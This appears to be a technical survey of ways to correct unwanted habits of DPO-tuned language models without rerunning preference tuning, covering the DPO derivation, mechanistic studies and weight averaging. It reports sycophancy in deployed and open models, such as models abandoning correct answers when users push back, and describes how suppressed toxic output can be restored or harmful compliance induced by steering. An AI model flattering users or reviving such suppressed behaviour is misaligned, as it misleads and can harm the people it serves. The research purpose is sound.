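# Correcting preference-tuned language models without retraining

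## Preference tuning, the implicit reward and what counts as a correction

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and adjust the model's weights to make replies like the better ones more likely. This stage shapes much of a chat assistant's manner, including how long it writes, when it refuses and how it responds to a user who is wrong. It can also produce unintended habits, such as padding, flattery or compliance with harmful requests. A developer can fix such a habit by repairing the data and running the tuning again, but that takes a lot of computing, and people outside the developer's team often lack the data. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to correct the finished model directly, by editing its weights, changing how it selects words, altering its internal activity or undoing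 the effect of particular training pairs.

Much of this work concerns models tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not train a separate model to score responses by human preference. With no scoring model to repair, a correction has to rely on comparing the language model before and after tuning.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token in the reply. The $\pi$ stands for "policy", the technical term for a model seen as a distribution over replies.

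A language model is first trained on a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then train it to imitate good replies to prompts. Preference tuning usually starts from the SFT model, which then serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The resulting checkpoint is the tuned model.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that good demonstrations are expensive to write and comparisons are cheaper to gather. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two replies, one labelled chosen ($y_w$, the winner) and one labelled rejected ($y_l$, the loser). People can supply the labels, but so can a language model. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, sampled replies from a pool of 20 language models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade them. They labelled the top reply chosen and a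 random other reply rejected, which produced 378,341 pairs, according to Xiao and Aranguri (2026) in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*.

To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about where the labels come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons. It supposes that each reply has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one reply to another depends on the difference:

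$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Equal rewards give a coin flip, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to the pairs, then train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

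averaged over prompts. The KL divergence is the average, over the model's own replies, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference. Without that price the model can drift into replies where the reward model is inaccurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

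For any fixed reward, this objective has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimise then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference model with each reply's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

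Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible reply. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got round this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and asking for the parameters that make the observed labels most likely gives the DPO loss:

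$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\hat r(x,y)$ is $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and the average is over the preference pairs. Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the current model ranks wrongly.

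The quantity $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, and the difference inside the loss, chosen minus rejected, is the margin. The implicit reward differs from the underlying reward by $\beta \log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. This gap is harmless for most purposes, because Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding any function of the prompt alone to a reward changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy. However, implicit rewards can only be used to compare replies to the same prompt, not replies to different prompts.

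### An example with three replies

Suppose a user asks whether an essay is ready to submit, and only three replies are possible. The helpful one points out a weak paragraph, the curt one is a bare "no", and the flattering one calls the essay brilliant. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original DPO experiments:

| Reply | Reference probability | Tuned probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
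| Helpful | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.051 |
| Curt | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.120 |
| Flattering | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.056 |

Tuning taught the model both a wanted preference (helpful over curt, a margin of 0.171) and an unwanted one (flattering over curt, 0.176). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of 0.171 means that an annotator would pick the helpful reply over the curt one only 54% of the time. But the optimal policy divides the reward by $\beta$ before exponentiating, so the same margin multiplies the odds of helpful against curt by 5.6, from 0.6 to 3.3. Adding 1 to all three rewards would not change the tuned column.

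The flattering reply could have gained probability in two ways. Annotators may have chosen flattery over curtness in some pairs, or the data may have contained no flattery at all. Flattery could gain even then, because a pair that compares a helpful reply with a curt one constrains only the ratio of their probabilities. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) showed that training can bring the loss close to its minimum by driving the rejected reply's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen reply's. Both probabilities can fall together, and the lost probability then goes to replies outside the pair. In the example, the curt reply lost 0.35, of which 0.15 went to flattery.

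The implicit reward therefore describes exactly how the two models differ, but it is a less reliable guide to what annotators valued. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that the derivation's match between rewards and policies is exact when every reply's probability has its own free parameter, whereas the parameters of a real network can express only a subset of reward functions. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that implicit reward models tend to generalise worse than explicit ones trained on the same data, especially on unfamiliar inputs. These limitations are tolerable for corrections that only need to know what tuning changed, but they weaken the case for corrections that treat the log-ratio as a measure of quality.

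### Preferences nobody meant to teach

Length is the best-documented case. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained two models on judgments from 227 real annotators. DPO lengthened the average answer by 96 tokens in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 68 in the 8-billion-parameter model. AllenAI's report on a newer model, *Olmo 3* (2025), also describes a length bias in preference data before filtering.

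Formatting shifts in a similar way. In examples from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), DPO on labels from an ordinary reward model increased bold text and the number of paragraphs as well as length. Xiao and Aranguri found that OLMo 2's DPO stage introduced bold titles, wordier answers to "Hi" and some compliance with harmful requests. The labels are part of the cause. In the sample examined in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), when only one reply of a pair used list-style structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time.

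The best-known case of flattery is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the problem was probably caused by several changes acting together, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. No evaluation before launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April, adjusted the system prompt late on the 27th and began restoring the previous version on the 28th. The company trained this model by reinforcement learning on several reward signals and does not describe the update as DPO, so the episode illustrates the hazard of preference data in general. The full rollback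 also gave up whatever else the update had improved.

Studies disagree on how much sycophancy comes from preference tuning, and the answer limits what some corrections can achieve. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions that it answered correctly, then had a simulated user disagree. The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, although the preference data contained no overt instance of this behaviour. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three model families, including OLMo 3, on three sycophancy benchmarks. In every comparison, the SFT model already had at least 92% of the preference-tuned model's sycophancy score. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage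 points on average.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. Three of those four increases were in OLMo 3, so both groups saw DPO push that model in the same direction, and both saw a decrease under pushback for Tülu 3, another open model. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the disagreement about size. Yang and colleagues used up to four escalating rebuttals, under which the SFT version of OLMo 3 already gave way about 60% of the time, leaving less room for DPO to increase that rate. Either way, a correction that moves a model back toward its reference can at best restore the reference's behaviour, so if the SFT model flatters users, the corrected model will too.

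Not all learned agreement is a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of three preference datasets, found that chosen replies were only somewhat more validating than rejected ones on average, and that the gaps were often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A correction that suppressed all agreement would also remove this appropriate agreement.

### What "without retraining" means

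Here "without retraining" means without rerunning preference tuning. Averaging two sets of weights, running a second model alongside the first, and adding a vector to the activations all qualify. Unlearning is a borderline case. It trains the model further to remove the effect of particular examples, but the run is short, starts from the tuned model, and may use only a small part of the data.

The original method of flipping preference pairs, which swaps their chosen and rejected labels, does not count as a correction here because it requires retraining. Xiao and Aranguri could find the responsible pairs without training, but they had to run DPO again from the SFT checkpoint for every change they tested. Such reruns are still useful for comparison, since they show what removing a given set of pairs would have done.

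What a person can attempt depends mostly on what that person has access to.

| Correction | Weights | Activations | Output probabilities | Original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving weights toward the reference, or extrapolating beyond the tuned model | Both checkpoints | No | No | No |
| Subtracting one behaviour's direction from the weights | Tuned model, plus copies fine-tuned to show the behaviour | No | No | No |
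| Decoding with the implicit reward | No | No | Both models, at every token | No |
| Steering activations | No edit | Tuned model, as it runs | No | No |
| Finding and flipping pairs | Both checkpoints, then a rerun | Reference model | No | Yes |
| Unlearning pairs | Tuned model, with gradients | No | Tuned model, during training | Yes, or close substitutes |

A customer who reaches a model only through a company's interface usually has no access to the tuned model's weights, the reference model or the preference pairs. Someone who downloads open weights has the tuned model and sometimes the reference. Very few developers also publish the pairs, and this research often uses OLMo models because their pairs are public. Liu and colleagues note that decoding with two models doubles the time and memory needed for generation. They found that mixing the weights needed less of both but worked somewhat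 worse.

### Targeting, durability and side effects

Targeting is how far a correction changes the unwanted behaviour while leaving other learned preferences alone, so it takes two numbers. For the first, Ferrara and colleagues supply a convenient scale:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{a_{\text{tuned}} - a_{\text{corrected}}}{a_{\text{tuned}} - a_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $a$ is the rate of the unwanted attribute, such as average length or the frequency of flattery. Zero means no change from the tuned model, and one means a return to the reference rate. The second number is the share of a wanted margin that survives. In the three-reply example, going all the way back to the reference removes 100% of the added flattery and keeps none of the preference for helpful over curt. An ideally selective correction would cancel only the boost to flattery, leaving weights of 0.50, 0.15 and 0.20, which rescale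 to 0.588, 0.176 and 0.235. The wanted margin survives whole. The share removed is 76%, because the flattering reply still inherits part of what the curt one lost.

A high removal rate can be misleading, because the correction may have introduced the opposite bias. In experiments by Ferrara and colleagues, R-DPO, a variant of DPO with a length penalty, removed 77% to 89% of the added length. They also compared how well the implicit reward predicted annotators' choices on pairs that differed in length and on pairs that did not. Ordinary DPO predicted choices better when the lengths differed, which is a sign of length bias. Under R-DPO the gap turned negative because the model had acquired a preference for short answers.

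Matched pairs give a more direct test. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote replies to exaggerate one feature while holding the rest roughly constant, then counted how often a preference model favoured the exaggerated version and how often it disagreed with the human majority. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) average the squared margin over pairs that differ only in features that should not matter. An average of zero means the model has no preference within these pairs, and the calculation only requires running both models over the text. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that DPO's implicit reward correlates weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on replies the tuned model writes, so testing only on the preference data may miss the bias.

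A correction's durability is how much of its effect remains on new prompts, late in a long conversation, or after further training or compression. For example, a steering vector that removes 60% of the added flattery in the first turn and 30% by the tenth has kept half its effect. The habits being corrected can also be durable. The sycophancy that Blank and colleagues measured in OLMo 3 held steady through a later stage of reinforcement learning.

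Side effects are any measured change other than the intended one. The KL divergence between the corrected and the tuned model measures the total change but not whether it is good or bad, so researchers add specific tests. Xiao and Aranguri report mathematical reasoning, instruction following and refusals of safe prompts alongside the rate of the behaviour they set out to remove. A correction can also replace one bias with another. When Ferrara and colleagues ran R-DPO at its published strength on the smaller model, answers fell sharply to 138 tokens, and the share that used Markdown formatting rose to 0.70, compared with 0.62 under ordinary DPO.

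## What preference tuning changes inside the model

Where preference tuning puts a habit in a model affects how precisely a developer can remove it. If a few neurons produced flattery, for example, switching them off would be enough. If tuning had instead pushed every reply along one shared internal direction, reversing that push would remove helpfulness along with the flattery. Studies of DPO offer evidence for both possibilities and for some in between. Much of this research concerns toxicity, because toxic text is easy to elicit and software can score it.

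### Neurons, the residual stream and activation patching

All the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers (a vector) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the hidden state $h$ with a stored vector $e_w$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary. It then exponentiates and rescales these dot products, called logits, to get the next-token probabilities.

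Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. The MLP's output is a sum over thousands of neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(k_i \cdot x)$$

The key vector $k_i$ determines which states excite neuron $i$, and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The activation $m_i$ measures how strongly the neuron responds, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Llama, Gemma and Mistral models compute $m_i$ with an extra multiplication, but the sum has the same form. If a neuron's value vector points towards the $e_w$ of an insult, the neuron makes that insult more likely whenever its activation is positive.

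Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what a hidden state contains. The probe is a direction whose dot product with the state separates, for example, toxic text from harmless text. A probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use activation patching. They record an activation in one model, run a second model on the same text, replace the matching activation with the recorded one and measure how the output changes. If an activation from the tuned model makes the untuned model behave more like the tuned one, that activation carries part of what tuning changed.

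### Suppressed but still present

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied these tools to GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They fitted a toxicity probe to labelled online comments and looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed in a similar direction to the probe. Many of the best matches promoted swear words and insults. The researchers then ran DPO on machine-generated pairs, each with a harmless and a toxic continuation of the same Wikipedia sentence. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

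Training barely changed the toxic neurons. All the model's parameters, including theirs, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their old values. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, and 1 means exactly.) But small changes in the value vectors of earlier layers added up to a consistent offset in the residual stream that reached the toxic neurons, so they activated less. Most of those value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. They still contributed to it because most neurons in GPT-2 have a slightly negative activation when idle, which flips the sign of whatever they add.

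Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the capability for toxic text without removing it. When they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons in the tuned model by ten, toxicity returned to 0.458 with no loss of fluency. A larger key vector makes a neuron respond more strongly to the states that still activate it, but does not change the offset. The test therefore shows that the old behaviour was still available, but it does not establish that DPO had worked mainly by reducing the activity of those seven neurons.

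The tuned model can probably still produce the reference model's briefer or franker replies, which is encouraging for someone correcting a habit that tuning added. But it can probably also still produce any toxic text that tuning suppressed, so a correction that weakens the whole offset may bring that back too.

### Four groups of neurons instead of a few toxic ones

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain. They trained GPT-2 medium and three larger models on Lee and colleagues' preference pairs and tested them on the same 1,199 prompts, with a different toxicity classifier. Then, in each pre-DPO model, they set chosen neurons to their average activation after DPO. Each cell below gives the toxicity score, then an F1 score, which is a rough check on language quality based on word overlap with the real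 continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 / 0.193 | 0.210 / 0.195 | 0.465 / 0.193 | 0.139 / 0.170 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 / 0.225 | 0.241 / 0.221 | 0.488 / 0.225 | 0.278 / 0.207 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 / 0.231 | 0.245 / 0.228 | 0.482 / 0.231 | 0.260 / 0.213 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 / 0.221 | 0.191 / 0.223 | 0.455 / 0.232 | 0.138 / 0.209 |

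Patching the 256 neurons most aligned with the toxicity probe reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. So these neurons account for some of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, the model Lee and colleagues studied, but very little of it in the newer Llama and Gemma models.

Yang and colleagues looked for the rest by calculating how much each neuron's contribution, $m_i v_i$, had moved along the toxicity direction. Between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less toxicity after DPO, and the others contributed more. They describe this as a delicate balance of opposing effects. The results also fit a more mundane explanation, that most neurons' changes have little to do with toxicity and a slight bias adds up over several hundred thousand of them.

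The four groups in the table contain only neurons that contributed less to toxicity after DPO. Yang and colleagues sorted them by whether the value vector points towards toxicity or away from it, and by whether the activation before DPO was positive or negative. DPO lowered activations in the two groups whose value vectors point towards toxicity and raised them in the two whose vectors point away. Patching all four groups produced 121% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 medium, 117% in Mistral, 94% in Gemma and 85% in Llama.

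The patch beat DPO in two models, which is unsurprising because it leaves out every neuron that moved the wrong way. In Llama, 15% of DPO's effect is missing despite that advantage, so some of the effect probably runs through attention or depends on details that the averages erase. The patch also lowered the F1 score by 5% to 12%, whereas DPO barely changed it. Fixing a neuron at its average stops it from responding to the prompt, which may explain part of that loss. The patch did better than DPO on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. In Llama, DPO raised log perplexity from 1.94 to 2.69, while the patch left it at 1.94.

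Yang and colleagues then tried to get the same result without a DPO model to copy. They changed activations by 1% in the 55% of neurons most aligned with the probe, in the direction that reduces toxicity. This matched DPO's toxicity score on Llama and beat it on the other three models, but F1 fell by between 0.010 and 0.029.

On this account, there is no short list of neurons to delete, which may be due more to DPO than to toxicity. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO with a method that trains toxic content out of the hidden states. The erasure method's changes were mostly in the deeper layers and at the toxic tokens themselves, while DPO's were weaker and spread over more tokens and layers. A developer could still counter such a diffuse change by acting on the residual stream, where the small contributions add up. This can correct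 one learned preference without affecting the others only if different preferences add up to different directions.

### The case for a single direction

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that they do not. In their view, DPO amounts to adding one vector to the model's hidden states. The argument starts from the logits. Suppose the chosen and rejected replies are single tokens, $y_w$ and $y_l$. The normalising term cancels, and

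$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = \langle h(x),\, v \rangle, \qquad v = e_{y_w} - e_{y_l}$$

The quickest way to favour the chosen token is therefore to move $h(x)$ along $v$. Raina and colleagues infer that DPO moves hidden states in the same direction for every prompt.

The inference is invalid because $v$ depends on the pair. For the replies "Yes" and "No", $v$ points from one word to the other, while for "Sorry" and "Sure" it points in a different direction. Summed over thousands of pairs, these vectors might leave one dominant direction, several, or very little. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) make the same objection and add that for longer replies the identity is exact only at the token where the two first differ. After that token, the model processes two different texts with different hidden states, so no single dot product gives the gap.

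The measurements are stronger than the derivation. Raina and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on two public preference datasets and recorded final-layer hidden states before and after. They averaged the shifts over held-out prompts to get $v^\star$. Most individual shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with this mean. The matrix of shifts was nearly rank-one, since its second principal direction was less than a tenth as large as its first. They then subtracted $\lambda v^\star$ from the tuned model's hidden states as it generated text. Scores for alignment and agreement with annotators' choices fell steadily as $\lambda$ grew, and near $\lambda = 1$ the model behaved almost as it had before DPO.

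This inversion experiment sounds like independent proof that one direction carries the learned preferences. Much of it follows from the cosines. Suppose every shift has length 1 and a cosine of 0.94 with the mean. The mean then has length 0.94, and subtracting it from any one shift leaves a remainder of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.94^2} \approx 0.34$, or about 12% of the original squared length. The tuned model's final states are now close to the old ones, and the logits are a simple function of those states, so the old behaviour should mostly return whatever the direction means. (The paper also uses the symbol $v^\star$ both for the measured mean shift and for a difference of token embeddings, which nothing in the derivation makes equal.)

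A constant shift at the final layer can also express only a limited kind of preference. Leaving aside a last normalisation step, adding $v^\star$ changes the logit of token $w$ by $\langle v^\star, e_w \rangle$, which is the same for every prompt, so each token in the vocabulary gets a fixed bonus or penalty. This could plausibly make a model wordier or more likely to use bold type, but it could not by itself teach a model to refuse a harmful request and answer a harmless one that looks similar. Any change that depends on the prompt must come from variation in the size of the shift or from the remainder, and average scores are poor at detecting such changes.

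If this account were completely right, targeted correction would be impossible. If we treat each of the three replies from the earlier example as a single token and subtract half of the learned shift, the probabilities become 0.42 for the helpful reply, 0.30 for the curt one and 0.29 for the flattering one. This removes 43% of the added flattery, but also exactly half of the wanted margin between helpful and curt. Any choice of $\lambda$ that reduces the flattery also reduces that margin.

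The evidence does not establish that conclusion. It comes mainly from the final layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and the analysis pools all prompts. Flattery that appears only when a user is wrong would affect few of those prompts and could be part of the small remainder that the shared direction does not explain. A stronger test would subtract the shared direction and check whether two learned preferences weaken at the same rate.

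### Do the middle layers carry the preferences?

A developer who knew which layers carry a preference could edit only those layers. In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) looked for such layers by patching activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into the base model, one layer at a time. On 80 preference pairs, the patches raised the log-probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, with the largest effect around layer 8 of 16 and little effect near the first and last layers. Patching in random noise or the base model's own activations had almost no effect.

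The instruct model differs from the base model by all of its post-training, including supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference tuning. Patching a whole hidden state at layer 8 also brings in everything the tuned model computed up to that layer. The peak therefore shows where the accumulated difference has the most influence on the layers above, which is not necessarily where the model learned it.

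Some of the supporting results are weaker than they first appear. A sparse regression also selected layer 8, but with a negative coefficient, so larger differences at that layer predicted smaller gains. Patching only four principal components of the layer-9 activations worked as well as patching all of them. But those components describe the tuned model's activations, not the difference between the two models, so they do not establish that tuning made a low-rank change. Activations recorded on chosen replies raised the margin and those recorded on rejected replies lowered it, but the wording of the replies could partly explain this.

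The study's most useful result for corrections, reported in its appendix, is that patching in the other direction, from the base model into the tuned one, changed the preference margin very little. Middle-layer activations from the tuned model gave the base model some of the tuned behaviour, but replacing them in the tuned model did not remove it. Chaudhury reads this as a one-way flow of alignment information. It could equally mean that the tuned model's other layers rebuild the behaviour, in which case a correction at a single layer would fail.

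In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025) froze each model and trained small add-on matrices, called low-rank adapters, in chosen layers only. With the same number of trainable parameters, adapters in the middle third reached a lower DPO loss on held-out pairs than adapters spread over all layers, by 0.0086 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0057 on Llama-3.1-8B. These gains are small. A model that has learned nothing has a loss of 0.693, and the best nine-layer window on Qwen reached 0.675. Lower loss also did not reliably mean better replies. On Llama, both automated judges preferred the replies produced with adapters spread over all layers to those produced with middle-layer adapters.

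Probing points to a broadly similar location. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six preference-tuning methods on three model families. Probes usually separated chosen from rejected replies best in layers between the early-middle and late-middle of the network. DPO made the two harder to separate in Llama and Qwen models, which the researchers link to a rotation of features the models already had. They did no patching, so the results show where the information can be read, but not whether the model acts on it there.

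The middle layers are therefore a sensible place to try a correction first, especially one that acts on hidden states. This evidence doesn't show that a particular habit, such as flattery, has its own layer.

### How many small changes can make one shift

The accounts conflict partly because they describe different things. Yang and colleagues counted neurons, Raina and colleagues measured hidden states, and Chaudhury tested the influence of whole layers. Thousands of slightly altered neurons can add up to one consistent shift in the residual stream. Lee and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 medium, where the hidden states at layer 19 moved in a consistent direction although no single weight had changed much. A shift can also begin to matter in the middle of the network and still be largest near the end, because later layers add to what they receive. Raina and colleagues found the strongest evidence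 of a single direction from about layer 22 upwards.

The weights look different again. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, examined the weight difference Δ that DPO produced in Tülu 3 8B. Most individual weights had not moved, but the changes were spread about evenly over the layers, and the average matrix of changes had 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. At first sight that contradicts a rank-one account. It does not have to. Write $\Delta W$ for the change to one weight matrix and split its input $x$ into the average over all prompts, $\mu$, and a remainder:

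$$\Delta W x = \Delta W \mu + \Delta W (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every prompt, whatever the rank of $\Delta W$. If the average is large compared with the remainder, even a full-rank change to the weights shifts the hidden states in nearly the same direction across prompts.

Rank is a poor guide to what a model learned. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, points out that a random matrix scores 99.6% on a similar count, so a figure near 100% means little. Other measures do find structure. When Altaf ran DPO on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the strongest direction in each matrix of weight changes held on average 5.8% of the total squared size, compared with 0.6% for noise.

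Editing only such strong directions could miss the learned preferences. Altaf tested this with a second DPO run on the same 10,000 pairs, after swapping the labels in a random half of them so that there was no net preference to learn. The first model picked the chosen reply in 65% of held-out pairs and the second in 51%, which is about chance. Yet the weight changes were almost identical in size and shape. Their leading directions overlapped by 0.27, about as much as those of two ordinary DPO runs with different random seeds (0.28). At this modest strength of training, the largest weight changes mostly reflect training on those texts rather than the preferences, which occupy some small part of the change that can't be identified by size. Running the same control on hidden states would help to settle what Raina and colleagues' shared direction is.

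Corrections that use the whole of Δ or the whole mean shift are therefore likely to change other habits along with the one being corrected. A selective correction needs examples of the particular habit, from which a direction for that habit alone can be isolated. Some evidence suggests that such directions exist even after tuning on mixed data. Xiao and Aranguri used pairs of replies with and without the harmful compliance that OLMo 2 picked up during DPO to build a vector for it. Adding the vector to the SFT model raised its rate of harmful replies from near zero to 29% on prompts designed to trigger the behaviour. A version that took some of its activations from the DPO model had almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.96, but raised the rate to only 19%.

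## Moving the weights back toward the reference model

Isolating a direction for one habit takes examples of that habit. A cruder correction needs only the two checkpoints, and keeps a fraction λ of everything that preference tuning changed:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \lambda\Delta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Here θ is the full list of a model's parameters. The developer loads both checkpoints and computes this weighted average for every parameter at several values of λ, perhaps in steps of 0.1. The developer then tests each mixture on a validation set that measures the unwanted habit, the wanted preferences and general ability. The best mixture is saved as an ordinary model, which takes no more compute to run than the tuned model. The averaging involves no training and doesn't need a GPU, though testing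 the mixtures usually needs one.

### Why the average of two models still works

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the average of two good models could easily be a bad one. After preference tuning it usually isn't, mainly because Δ is small. Let $z(\theta)$ be the logits a model computes for some text. Expanding around the reference model gives

$$z(\theta_{\text{ref}} + \lambda\Delta) = z(\theta_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda J\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 Q + \dots$$

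where $J$ holds the first derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters and $Q$ collects the second-order terms. At λ = 1 the left side is the tuned model's logits. If $Q$ and the later terms are negligible, $J\Delta$ is just the difference between the two models' logits, and so

$$z(\theta(\lambda)) \approx (1-\lambda)\,z(\theta_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\,z(\theta_{\text{tuned}})$$

Mixing the weights therefore approximates mixing the logits. The leading error is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(1-\lambda)Q$, which vanishes at both ends and is largest halfway.

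The approximation also shows what λ does to the implicit reward. Exponentiating and rescaling the mixed logits gives next-token probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_{\text{tuned}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\lambda}$. This multiplies the implicit reward by λ, which has the same effect as raising the coefficient β to β/λ. Keeping half of Δ should give roughly the model that tuning with twice the β would have produced. (For whole replies the match is looser, because the rescaling happens separately at each token.)

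Mixing sometimes works even when the second-order terms are not small. Two networks are linearly mode-connected if the training loss along the straight line between their weights stays about as low as it is at the ends. Models that start from the same checkpoint often have this property. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) reports that the loss changes smoothly along the path between the base and post-trained versions of its student models, on data with and without written reasoning.

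The property tends to fail for networks trained from different random starting points. Reordering a network's hidden neurons leaves its function unchanged, as *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) points out, so two networks can behave alike and have very different weights. For example, a network with two neurons can compute $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$, which equals $x$. Swapping the neurons gives the same function, but averaging the original with the swapped copy sets every weight to zero, so the result outputs zero for any input. A preference-tuned model avoids this problem because its neurons started in the reference model's order and training changed their weights only slightly. This becomes less reliable as training gets longer or more aggressive.

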